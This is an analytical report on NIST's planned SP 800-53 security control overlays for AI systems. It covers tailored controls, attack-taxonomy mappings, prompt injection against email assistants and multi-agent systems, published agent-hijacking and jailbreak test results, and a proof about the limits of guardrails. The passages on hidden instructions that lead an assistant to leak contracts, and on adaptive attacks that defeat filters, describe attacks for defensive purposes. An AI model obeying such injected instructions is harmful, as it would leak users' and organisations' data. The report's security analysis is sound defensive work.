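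2. **Identify what the organisation should already have.** NIST assumes that the system is moderate-impact and that the organisation has put the moderate baseline in place. It marks each control as inside or outside that baseline.
3. **Tailor the controls.** NIST adapts each control to the use case and states whether it applies during model training, deployment or maintenance. It labels a control "continuous" if it applies throughout.

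The overlay can include controls that are already in the baseline. Five of the 11 sample entries are for such controls, because NIST thinks organisations need advice on applying them to AI. The organisation already has to implement these controls, but the overlay may extend the work to parts of the system that the security team had overlooked.

NIST has not yet defined the life-cycle phases but plans to do so. The phases can overlap. If the maintenance model learns from each completed repair, the company is training it while using it, so it would be hard to say which phase the company is in and which entries apply.

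The method also starts from attacks, so it can miss failures that happen without an attacker, such as inaccuracy caused by poor design. Vassilev and colleagues exclude these failures. If the maintenance model misses a failing pump because its developers had too few examples of that failure, the taxonomy has no number for the problem. NIST can still mention such problems when it explains a control, as it does when it warns of bias and drift under CM-04 (Impact Analyses), but the method doesn't require NIST staff to look for them.

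### What an entry contains

Each entry follows the same template:

- **The control's code and name**
- **Moderate baseline:** yes or no
- **Life-cycle phases:** training, deployment, maintenance or continuous
- **Assumptions:** what NIST expects the organisation to have already, such as an organisation-wide system for managing accounts
- **Tailoring:** any values for parameters, changes to the requirement or changes to the discussion, with related controls and references where useful
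- **Attack numbers:** the attacks in the taxonomy that the control is relevant to

In SP 800-53, the "discussion" is the explanatory text that follows a control's requirement. It may state the control's purpose or give examples, but it adds no requirements.

The table below lists all 11 entries. Besides the attacks introduced earlier, it includes targeted poisoning (making a model fail on particular inputs), reconstruction (recovering training data from a model) and property inference (learning general facts about the training data, such as how much of it concerns one group). The numbers are the final digits of the NISTAML codes.

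| Entry | In moderate baseline? | Phases | Attacks cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Continuous | Model poisoning (.011), data poisoning (.013) |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Training, maintenance | Targeted poisoning (.024), model poisoning (.026) |
| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Continuous | Evasion (.022) |
| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Continuous | Targeted poisoning (.024), model poisoning (.026) |
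| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Training, deployment | Data poisoning (.013), evasion (.022), supply-chain attacks (.05), model poisoning (.051) |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | No | Training, deployment | Evasion (.022) |
| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Training, deployment, maintenance | Evasion (.022) |
| SC-05(03), Denial-of-Service Detection and Monitoring | No | Deployment, maintenance | Model extraction (.031) |
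| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Deployment, maintenance | Privacy attacks in general (.03), model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Continuous | Model poisoning (.026) |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Continuous | Model extraction (.031) |

NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements that it may include but has not yet tailored. They range from checks on input data to automatic voltage controls for power equipment. Eight deal with personal information, including consent and de-identification. If NIST kept all 48, the overlay would have 59 entries. The sample would then be less than a fifth of the overlay, so patterns in it may not hold for the whole.

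### Four entries in detail

#### AC-06: least privilege

NIST keeps the least privilege requirement unchanged. In the control's discussion section, it explains what the requirement covers in a predictive AI system, including people, services, models, AI agents and pipelines (automated sequences of steps such as preparing data and training a model).

NIST suggests that organisations consider giving separate identities to training pipelines, inference services (which run finished models on new data) and monitoring agents. It also suggests limiting service accounts to specific data sets, model files and computing resources.

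In the maintenance example, the company could let its training pipeline read the sensor archive and save a new version of the model. Its inference service could load the model but not change it, so an attacker who took over that service could not use the service's account to poison the model. NIST adds that people and programs will need different access at different times, so the company may have to remove a developer's permission to alter the model once training ends.

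Most of this follows from the ordinary control, but stating it is useful because a security team used to reviewing staff accounts could easily forget the account that runs a model's nightly retraining.

#### RA-05: vulnerability scanning

Under the ordinary control, an organisation scans its systems for known weaknesses at intervals it chooses, and also when someone reports a new weakness that might affect them. It then analyses the results and fixes genuine problems within a time it sets.

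This is the only sample entry in which NIST proposes a value for a parameter, the scanning frequency. NIST proposes scanning when the organisation deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on the organisation's risk assessment. In the discussion, NIST adds that scans may also need to cover machine-learning frameworks, frequently updated specialist libraries, changing computing resources and model files.

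Tying scans to changes makes sense because if the company scans on the first of each month and installs a new library for retraining on the second, a known flaw could go unnoticed for four weeks. However, NIST does not define a "significant" change. For a model that learns from every repair, the company's definition could mean a scan every day or hardly ever. NIST also refers to risk-based intervals without specifying how long they should be, and it proposes no deadline for fixing what a scan finds.

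#### SA-11(02): threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how they might do it and what they could achieve. Under SA-11(02), an organisation requires the developer to do this and to analyse the system's vulnerabilities during development and testing. The enhancement is outside the moderate baseline, so including it in the overlay adds work even though NIST does not change its wording.

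NIST advises developers to keep reassessing threats until deployment and to track vulnerabilities in the model, data sets and tools. For predictive maintenance, that could mean checking who can alter a sensor's readings as well as who can log in to the server.

NIST assumes that the methods will be the same whether the organisation develops the system itself, leaves it to another internal team or buys it from a vendor. This assumption is demanding for bought models because a small company may be unable to inspect a large vendor's training data, or to make the vendor analyse it in a particular way, unless the contract provides for it.

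The ordinary enhancement has four blanks: the background information the developer must use, the tools and methods, the level of rigour, and the criteria for accepting the evidence. NIST fills in none of them in the sample. A minimum list of attacks to consider would have been an obvious entry, especially as NIST already had the taxonomy.

#### SC-07(10): preventing exfiltration

Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of information from a system. The ordinary wording of the control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at a frequency the organisation sets. Usual techniques include disconnecting unneeded network connections and looking for unexpected types or volumes of traffic.

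Attackers can also use model extraction and membership inference, both of which can work through ordinary-looking queries. No file leaves the network, so a monitor that looks for large transfers may miss these attacks. NIST therefore extends the discussion to information that leaks through normal use of the application. It suggests testing whether an attacker could introduce data into the model that would help extract more information later.

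NIST says that how often to test may depend on how sensitive the data is and how important the system is. It does not recommend a frequency for either of its use cases, although a parameter exists for specifying one.

NIST limits the entry to the deployment and maintenance phases because ordinary IT methods may prevent exfiltration during training. Labeling it "continuous" would be safer, because a training environment often holds the complete data set and several versions of the model. A single theft there could reveal more than thousands of queries would.

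### What could an assessor test?

When Pillitteri and Vassilev introduced the project, they observed that AI security guidelines are often very high-level, and listed a need for guidelines "that can be consistently assessed". They also noted that overlays can use the assessment procedures in SP 800-53A, the companion volume on how to check whether an organisation has implemented its controls.

Assessors judge a control's effectiveness against its requirement and parameters. The control catalogue defines effectiveness as the extent to which controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome (NIST, 2020). In the sample overlay, all 11 entries change the control's discussion section, one also sets a parameter, and none changes the requirement.

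This makes consistent assessment difficult. Suppose the maintenance company runs its training pipeline and its inference service under one shared account. Two assessors could reasonably reach different conclusions. One might record a weakness under AC-06, citing NIST's advice on separate identities. The other might decide that the account has only the access needed for its two jobs and pass it, since NIST only asks organisations to "consider" separate identities.

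RA-05's parameter makes it easier to assess. An assessor can compare the dates of model updates with the dates of scans and ask the company to explain any gaps. The assessor still has to accept or challenge the company's definition of a significant change, but has a written definition to examine.

The six entries from outside the moderate baseline also add requirements, even though their wording is unchanged. For example, once an organisation adopts SA-11(02), an assessor can ask for the threat model and check that it covers the training data. However, the organisation defines the rigour and acceptance criteria itself, so it largely sets the standard it has to meet.

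NIST's discussion of SA-15(01) contains one of the firmest statements in the sample, that organisations are not expected to deploy models that fail their own quality metrics. The ordinary enhancement requires a developer to define such metrics and provide evidence of meeting them, but does not make passing a condition of deployment. If NIST wants that condition to be binding, it should put it in the requirement. The template allows this, and the summary table in the outline has an empty column for it.

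Leaving most requirements unchanged lets organisations keep their existing assessment procedures, and general requirements are less likely to become obsolete when the technology changes. NIST also presented these entries as illustrations of the level of detail it had in mind, so the full draft may contain more changes. But the project's main advantage over the Cyber AI Profile is supposed to be that it is specific enough to implement and check. A long overlay made up almost entirely of new discussions would lose much of that advantage.

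### Do the attack numbers fit?

NIST plans to publish the finished overlays in several data formats as well as in the reports. An organisation worried about model extraction could then search for NISTAML.031 and find every relevant control. This will work only if the identifiers are correct, and several in the sample are doubtful.

The clearest problem is the entry for SC-05(03), which cites only model extraction (NISTAML.031). Under the ordinary enhancement, an organisation monitors for signs of denial-of-service attacks, which try to make a system unavailable, and checks that it has enough resources to withstand them. Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy attack, and an attacker copying a model usually wants it to keep answering. The taxonomy's energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014), which make a model use excessive energy or time, are a closer match.

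The choice has some basis in NIST's discussion, which mentions uncontrolled queries. An extraction attack may need many queries, so monitoring their volume could reveal one. But the discussion also mentions data that corrupts the model and altered test samples, which suggest poisoning and evasion. It also covers a "self-inflicted" denial of service, in which a model keeps updating itself out of control, and this can happen without an attacker. NISTAML.014 should probably come first in this entry, with NISTAML.031 as an addition.

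Other mappings are incomplete or indirect:

- **SI-04(02), real-time monitoring.** NIST names poisoning, evasion and extraction in the discussion, but cites only extraction.
- **RA-05, vulnerability scanning.** NIST cites two kinds of poisoning. Scanning may find a flawed library through which an attacker could reach the training data, but false sensor readings contain no software flaw for a scanner to detect. Since the discussion is mostly about frameworks and libraries, the number for supply-chain attacks (.05) would fit better.
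- **SC-07(10), exfiltration.** The attack numbers fit well. However, NIST supports the entry with a quotation on extraction from a section of the taxonomy about generative AI, without explaining how far it applies to predictive models.

Model poisoning has three numbers in the taxonomy: .011 as an attack on availability, .026 as an attack on integrity and .051 as a supply-chain attack. AC-06 (least privilege) cites only .011. Anyone searching for .026 would find CM-02, RA-05 and SI-03(08) but not AC-06, even though Pillitteri and Vassilev put least privilege first in their list of controls against model poisoning.

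SP 800-53 may lack a control for making models resist evasion, since its controls mostly protect the systems around a model. Four entries cite evasion's number (.022), more than cite any other, but they cover impact analysis, threat modelling, quality metrics and learning from earlier threats. None describes how developers can make a model resist altered inputs, for instance through adversarial training, which means training it on such inputs with the correct answers. SA-15(01) comes closest, since NIST suggests using metrics as benchmarks for resilience against known attacks. NIST invited reviewers to suggest missing controls, and one for resisting evasion seems worth suggesting.

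The sample also leaves out five of the 15 specific attacks numbered for predictive AI: clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoors, backdoor poisoning, black-box evasion and energy-latency attacks. NIST still has 48 controls to tailor and could cover these attacks there.

The numbers may also change. In June 2025, NIST added a note to the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, reporting an error on the page where the index of attacks begins. On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft of a new edition (NIST, 2026), with comments due by December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and adds a separate index for them. The January outline cites the 2025 edition throughout, so NIST will need to check every entry against the new index before it finishes the overlays.

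### The moderate-impact assumption

The overlay is short because it assumes that the moderate baseline is already in place. This assumption lets NIST safely leave out basics such as passwords, backups and staff training, but it suits some organisations much better than others.

Owners of low-impact systems are the most obvious omission. Their baseline does not include AC-06, so they cannot treat NIST's entry as extra advice on a control they already have. Threat modelling, SA-11(02), causes a similar problem. NIST says that the overlay may include an enhancement without its base control, on the assumption that the organisation has implemented the base control elsewhere. But NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) includes the base control, SA-11, only in the moderate and high baselines. Owners of low-impact systems who adopted SA-11(02) might therefore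 be enhancing a control they had never implemented.

Even a moderate-impact system may lack the base control that an enhancement builds on. One of the 48 further candidates is SA-17(03), which concerns formal evidence that a system matches its specification. SA-17 itself is only in the high baseline, so an organisation that had done everything NIST assumes would still be missing it.

If a hospital used predictive maintenance for its emergency generators, the system would be high-impact because a failure could do severe harm. The hospital could still use the overlay, but NIST would have tailored the controls for a system whose failure does less damage. The hospital would have to decide for itself whether to scan more often or analyse threats in greater depth.

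Many private companies do not use SP 800-53. By May 2026 NIST had made its expectations of them more explicit. In its slides, NIST assumes that an organisation has used, or is familiar with, the catalogue and the Risk Management Framework. The organisation should also have a security programme, an explicit risk tolerance and a process for assessing its controls. A manufacturer whose good security team follows different standards would first need to work out which SP 800-53 controls its existing measures match.

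Even an organisation that fits the assumption may have controls that do not cover its AI because, as Pillitteri and Vassilev pointed out, an organisation does not apply every control to every component of a system. For example, an agency might scan its office servers every week but never scan the rented machines on which it trains models. Pillitteri and Vassilev's method therefore includes a gap analysis, in which the organisation asks what its existing controls do and do not address.

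NIST asked reviewers for other ways to identify the controls that an organisation already has, and said that it would revisit the assumption after the workshop. It did not explain its doubts in detail. A likely reason is that if the assumption is wrong, NIST will have omitted a control that the organisation does not have.

NIST could replace the yes-or-no field with the names of the baselines that include each control. This would take little work because the information is already in NIST's own tables, and it would let owners of low- and high-impact systems see at once where their starting point differs. NIST could also name the base control that each enhancement depends on. A company that has no baseline would still need a list of the ordinary controls to put in place before starting on the overlay.

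## How well do security controls fit generative models and AI agents?

All 11 sample entries are for predictive AI. By early December 2026, NIST had published only short descriptions of the use cases for generative assistants, AI agents and AI developers, so there are no tailored controls to judge yet. The existing catalogue still gives a fair idea of the difficulties. Its controls suit the accounts, servers and files around a model, but they suit the model itself less well because none of them reliably stops a language model from following an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document.

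### The systems NIST still has to cover

**Generative assistants** create text, images or other content in response to prompts. In the scenarios from NIST's concept paper, as listed by Anton Abaya for the IT vendor Pellera, an organisation either runs the model itself or uses one that a third party hosts. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to draw on the organisation's own data, the web or both. In RAG, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (2025) describes a RAG system that NIST built for internal search.

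Security depends heavily on where the documents come from. Anyone can publish a web page, but an attacker usually needs access to a company's internal manuals to plant text in them.

**Single agents** make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision. According to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), an agent typically consists of at least one generative model and software that gives it tools. The email assistant from the earlier examples is an agent because it can send messages. Without that feature, it would be a generative assistant, which a different overlay covers. Abaya notes that organisations can combine overlays, and many will probably have to.

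**Multi-agent systems** contain several agents that coordinate their work. A company might have one agent read expense receipts, another check them against company policy and a third arrange payment. If someone hides an instruction in a receipt, the reading agent may pass it on, and the paying agent may treat it as a legitimate message from another agent. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the draft Cyber AI Profile has no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. NIST could add that guidance in this overlay.

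NIST's remaining use case is AI development, where most of the controls would apply before anyone uses the model.

### What NIST plans for AI developers

NIST already has two documents for developers, and it proposes to map SP 800-53 controls to both.

SP 800-218A, from 2024, adds AI practices to NIST's general guide to secure software development. It identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security, such as weights and training data, and recommends ways to protect them. For example, it advises developers to check the integrity of training data before using it.

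Draft NIST AI 800-1 concerns the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, for example to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the January 2025 version, NIST set seven objectives for developers, including anticipating misuse, protecting the model from theft, measuring the risk of misuse, and managing that risk before deployment.

A mapping from SP 800-218A to SP 800-53 could help a developer that follows SP 800-218A see which SP 800-53 controls it has already partly implemented. An agency buying a model could also use the mapping to ask for evidence in terms its assessors know. NIST describes the mapping as "resources pending", so it may not happen soon.

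Much of SP 800-218A should be easy to map. Protecting weights corresponds to least privilege (AC-06) and to the protection of stored information (SC-28), and checking training data corresponds to software and information integrity (SI-07). The objective on model theft in AI 800-1 would use many of the same controls. (These pairings are illustrations, since NIST has not published its own.)

The objectives on misuse are harder to match to existing controls. If a customer with a valid account asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it, confidentiality, integrity and availability may all be intact, because nobody has stolen or altered anything and the service is still running. SP 800-53 does require organisations to assess the risk of "unauthorized" use (RA-03), which could cover a customer who breaks the terms of service. But the catalogue has no control for measuring how much a model would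 help such a customer, or for deciding how much help is too much. NIST would have to extend a general control on risk assessment or developer testing to cover these tasks, which specialists are still learning to do.

### Where ordinary controls fit badly

NIST's concept paper, as quoted by MeriTalk, says that AI systems are mostly software but "introduce different security challenges and risks than traditional software". Three differences matter most for assistants and agents.

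#### Instructions and data arrive together

Injection attacks are an old problem. A customer might type a database command into the surname field, hoping the database will run it. Under SI-10, the SP 800-53 control for Information Input Validation, organisations check that inputs have the expected form. Programmers can also mark the surname as data, so the database treats it as a name whatever it contains.

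Language models have no equally dependable boundary. The email assistant receives its user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of text. Developers can label the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore any instructions in it, but the model may follow them anyway. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), prompt injection persists because of this difficulty and became a recurring problem in working systems during 2025.

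A company can still apply SI-10 to the assistant by limiting input length or rejecting invisible characters. But it can't specify the "expected form" of an email narrowly enough to exclude every malicious instruction, because some can look just like ordinary requests.

#### The agent has its user's permissions

Access controls check whether an account is allowed to do something. An AI assistant that works through an employee's account can read whatever the employee can read. If an attacker's email causes the assistant to forward a contract, the mail server allows it because the account is authorised to send that attachment.

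Giving the agent its own identity and permissions helps, partly because the logs then show whether the agent or the employee sent a message. NIST staff started a series of articles on this subject in 2026, which includes *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But a separate identity shows only which agent acted, not whether the idea came from the employee or from a stranger's email.

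Tool misuse and access control violations rank near the top of OWASP's list of ten core risks for AI agents, which is ordered by severity as experts judge it.

#### Behaviour can change while the code stays the same

Under CM-03, Configuration Change Control, an organisation reviews changes to a system before making them. Under SI-07, it uses tools such as checksums to detect unauthorised changes to software and information. Both controls work on a model file that the organisation holds, but an assistant's behaviour depends on more than that file. A vendor may replace the hosted model without changing its name or interface. An employee may add a document to the collection the assistant searches, which may change its answers even though every program stays the same.

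The company could put the model version and the document collection under change control, and ask the vendor to announce updates. It would also need to repeat its tests of the assistant's behaviour after a change, since a matching checksum can't show that the assistant still refuses the same requests. It may need to run each test more than once, because many models can give different answers to the same prompt.

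### What controls can do about prompt injection

Suppose an outsider sends an employee an email containing a hidden instruction to send recent contracts to another address. The table shows how some existing controls could limit the damage. NIST may choose others when it writes the overlays.

| Control | In moderate baseline? | Use with the email assistant | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
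| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | The assistant cannot open the contracts folder | It can still misuse whatever it can open |
| AC-04, Information Flow Enforcement | Yes | The mail system blocks attachments from the assistant to outside addresses | It can still mislead the employee or send files internally |
| SC-39, Process Isolation | Yes | Any code the assistant runs stays in a sandbox, away from other programs | The sandbox does not restrict tools that the assistant uses legitimately |
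| SI-15, Information Output Filtering | No | A filter looks for contract text or account numbers in outgoing messages | The assistant may reword the information so that the filter misses it |
| AU-12, Audit Record Generation | Yes | Logs record what the assistant read and sent | Someone still has to notice, and the contracts may already be gone |

These controls act at different points after the model has treated the email as an instruction, and none of them stops it from doing so. Least privilege and flow enforcement are the most dependable because they don't require any program to recognise an attack. If the assistant has no access to the contracts, the wording of an email won't give it access. A filter has to interpret language, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the model it protects.

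The dependable controls also reduce the assistant's usefulness the most. Employees wanted an assistant that could find a contract and send it to a client. The company could ask them to approve each external message, but people who approve fifty messages a day may soon stop reading them.

Logs are more useful when someone can act on them quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to monitor for unexpected activity, validate and secure the monitors, and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work. The advice is mainly for developers testing highly capable agents, and for incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions without any attacker, but the practices would also suit cases where an attacker hijacks an assistant.

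### What tests have found

In January 2025, NIST published a test of agent hijacking that used AgentDojo, an environment in which an agent does simulated office work while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) then developed new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating the attacks also helped the attacker, raising the average success rate from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts.

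The jump from 11% to 81% is a problem for anyone who assesses controls. An assessor using a standard set of known attacks could have concluded that the agent resisted nearly nine in ten attacks, even though the agent was the same for both results.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a much larger exercise, a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Only about one in 30 attempts, or more than 60,000, caused the agent to break its policy, for instance by accessing data without authorisation. But when Zou and colleagues turned the most effective attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, nearly all the agents broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 queries. They found little relation between a model's size or capability and its resistance to attack.

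Filters and similar defences have also done badly against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and prompt injection. They tailored their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

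Restricting what an agent can do looks more promising. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), built a system that plans its steps from the user's request alone, so text it reads later cannot change the plan. It also checks where data is going before using a tool. With these guarantees, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. An attacker could still put false information into a summary, but could not redirect the agent to a new task. The approach is more like AC-04 than a filter.

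All these results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The success rates will have changed, perhaps by a lot, but attackers who adapt and repeat their attempts are less likely to have lost their advantage.

Nobody appears to have published a test of SP 800-53 controls as a set on an assistant or agent. Existing experiments test either a model or one defence at a time. MITRE's SAFE-AI is relevant, but it is an assessment method. It uses NIST standards and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, to help assessors cover AI threats systematically. To measure how much the controls help, researchers would have to attack the same agent with no special controls, with the moderate baseline, and with the overlay added, then compare both the damage and the number of successful attacks. Until someone does this, the case for the overlays depends on reasoning about individual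 controls.

### NIST's mathematical result

On June 9, 2026, NIST announced a proof about the limits of guardrails, which are the policies, technical controls and monitors that keep an AI system within its rules. Apostol Vassilev, who also works on the overlays and the attack taxonomy, wrote the proof. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

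Vassilev treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the program can verify a proof of it. In the main theorem, prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a prompt *x* that the policy forbids, and a number *n*. Consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*".
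2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one produces another. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a pair, and outputs that prompt.
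4. This program is short. Its only part that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n*, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program so short can output.

This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

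Real systems limit prompt length, so Vassilev adds a version for finite context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A finite window allows only a finite number of prompts, so a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle. But Vassilev argues that the windows are now so large that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every string that fits.

#### How much does the proof establish?

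NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. This goes further than the argument above supports. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt. To block the prompt, a guardrail only has to determine whether the policy forbids it.

A guardrail that rejects every prompt is finite and useless, but no attack gets past it. The conclusion therefore also depends on the system having to accept legitimate prompts that are hard to tell from malicious ones. The proof of the finite version has a further weakness. It is meant to establish that there is a true statement the checker misses, but in one of its two cases the statement is false, so the checker is right not to accept it.

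Vassilev makes a better argument for NIST's conclusion elsewhere in the paper, when he discusses ambiguity. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A guardrail that relies on the wording will either block some honest people or let some dishonest ones through, and attackers can keep rephrasing. This argument fits the test results well, though it is not a mathematical proof. Vassilev himself cites the competition run by Zou and colleagues.

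The theorem also concerns which guardrails a prompt can get past, and has little bearing on what an agent can do afterwards. Vassilev counts approval steps and limits on actions as guardrails, but the theorem does not imply that an attacker's prompt could open a folder the assistant cannot access.

#### From certification to continuous updating

NIST uses the result to argue against a "one and done" approach to security, in which an organisation tests a system, fixes what it finds and then relies on the result. If attackers can always look for a new prompt, a certificate shows only how a particular set of guardrails performed against the attacks that the testers tried. Vassilev proposes three kinds of continuing work:

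- red teams search for new adversarial prompts before attackers find them;
- developers update the guardrails against each new prompt;
- organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

The proof is consistent with this because it doesn't include a method attackers could use to find a prompt that works. A prompt that gets past the old guardrails may fail against the new ones.

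The change is smaller than it sounds for users of SP 800-53, because continuous monitoring (CA-07), flaw remediation (SI-02) and incident handling (IR-04) are already in every baseline. But penetration testing (CA-08) is only in the high baseline, and its enhancement for red-team exercises, CA-08(02), is in none. NIST has organisations with moderate-impact systems in mind for the overlays, and they may therefore have no control that requires red teaming, which Vassilev puts first. Adding CA-08(02) to the generative and agent overlays, with a parameter for how often to repeat the exercise, would let an assessor check whether an organisation follows his advice.

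### The new taxonomy of attacks on agents

Continuous updating also requires a current list of attacks. NIST first published its taxonomy of attacks in January 2024 and, according to NIST, restructured the section on generative AI for the 2025 edition. The draft of November 9, 2026, SP 2400-102, covers agents.

According to NIST, the draft also covers mitigations for attacks on agents. Like earlier editions, it classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The new index for agents is probably the most useful addition for the overlays, because NIST must number these attacks before it can match them to controls.

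Vassilev and colleagues intend the taxonomy to give other standards and future practice guides a common language. The taxonomy's value for the agent overlays will depend partly on how it separates an attack's entry point from its effect. An instruction in an email might lead one agent to leak a file and another to delete it. If the taxonomy gives both attacks the same number, an organisation that searches for that number will get a long list of controls without learning which ones limit the harm it is worried about.

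### Are incomplete controls worth having?

Vassilev makes an economic case for securing these systems. Defenders can try to make finding a successful attack cost more than attackers can afford, even though they can't make one impossible. He compares this to ordinary software, where finding and exploiting an unknown flaw has often required the resources of a state. He accepts that the work may be expensive and provides only partial security.

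Layering controls makes each attack less likely to succeed. Suppose a filter misses one malicious email in ten, and the model follows the instructions in one in ten of those it receives. A single email then has a 1% chance of success, much lower than with the filter alone. But an attacker who sends 100 different emails has about a 63% chance that at least one works, assuming the attempts are independent. A persistent attacker will also learn from the failures, so the real chance could be higher.

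Vassilev partly acknowledges a weakness in the economic argument. He says that when hackers find a flaw in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system with the same flaw. Thousands of companies may use the same language model, so once one attacker finds a flaw, many others can use it without repeating the search. Zou and colleagues found that successful attacks often transferred between models as well.

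This makes the controls outside the model more important. A prompt that works on one company's assistant may also work on another's, but its effect depends on which folders each assistant can open and where it can send messages. A company can set both limits without waiting for a better model. If its assistant can read only the current user's mail and cannot send attachments outside the company, the same 100 emails may produce some odd replies and a bad summary, but the assistant will not leak the contracts.

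## How do the security documents connect to the AI Risk Management Framework?

NIST connects the security documents to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) mainly by cross-reference. The AI RMF refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for help with security, and NIST presents the Cyber AI Profile and the overlays as companions to the AI RMF. NIST has not yet shown which outcomes, controls and actions correspond to each other, so an organisation that wants to use the documents in a single programme has to work out much of that mapping itself.

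### The links in the texts

"Secure and resilient" is one of the AI RMF's seven trustworthiness characteristics. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. A resilient system can withstand unexpected events, or unexpected changes in its environment or use. Resilience therefore covers some problems that involve no attacker. For example, a company's email assistant may fail if the company starts selling abroad and the assistant has to handle six new languages.

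The AI RMF leaves the detail of security to other frameworks, and the Cyber AI Profile covers only security, which is a sensible division of labour in principle.

The links are much weaker in the Profile's tables. None of the 106 rows cites the AI RMF, although the row on data inventories (ID.AM-07) recommends NIST's Privacy Framework for managing privacy risk. The Profile does quote the AI RMF's definition of an AI system in a footnote and includes the AI RMF in its list of references.

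The rows of the draft Profile do not refer to the AI RMF. According to a footnote, this is because NIST is revising the framework, as the federal AI Action Plan requires, and will include it in a future version of the Profile. The footnote is attached to a note on the source of the SP 800-53 controls in each row, so NIST probably intends to list AI RMF subcategories beside those controls. Waiting avoids mapping 106 outcomes to a text that may soon change. Until the new version appears, a security manager reading the draft row by row could easily miss that a second framework applies to the same system.

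Megas and colleagues write that NIST is developing the overlays partly to "support the adoption of the AI Risk Management Framework", but do not explain how. The overlays would most likely do this through Measure 2.7, the AI RMF subcategory on evaluating security and resilience. A company that had implemented and assessed an overlay's controls would have good evidence for that subcategory, but much less for the ones on fairness or explainability. On the overlay project's page, NIST names three AI documents that the overlays will draw on: its guide to secure AI development, its draft on the misuse of powerful models, and its taxonomy of attacks. The list does not include the AI RMF or the Generative AI Profile.

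In its FAQ on the overlays, NIST says organisations can use the AI RMF and the older Risk Management Framework at the same time, because the security of an AI system is closely tied to that of the infrastructure it runs on. This is a good reason to apply ordinary security controls to AI, but the explanation doesn't cover which framework to start with or how to use the results of one when applying the other.

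NIST also compares the overlays to the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each AI RMF subcategory. NIST says organisations can use as many or as few suggestions from either as suits them. This works well for the Playbook, where most suggestions make sense on their own, but it is riskier for an overlay because enhancements such as SA-11(02) build on a base control that the organisation may not have.

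### The three kinds of guidance compared

The table compares the Cyber AI Profile, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) and an overlay. The overlay column is based on the sample for predictive AI and on how SP 800-53 controls usually work.

| | Cyber AI Profile | Overlay | Generative AI Profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Unit of guidance** | A cybersecurity outcome, with priorities and considerations | A control or enhancement, tailored to a type of AI | A suggested action, linked to an AI RMF subcategory and to one or more of twelve risks |
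| **Whose harm counts** | Mainly the organisation's, and that of individuals exposed to its cybersecurity risks | The organisation's and individuals', after a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | That of people, organisations and society, whatever the cause |
| **Is an attacker assumed?** | Usually, though some rows cover a model's own mistakes | Yes, since NIST selects controls by starting from a list of attacks | No, though several risks can involve one |
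| **Who carries it out** | The security team, with legal, purchasing and governance staff | System owners, engineers and developers, with an assessor to check | Developers, deployers, testers, subject experts and people who assess the system's effects |
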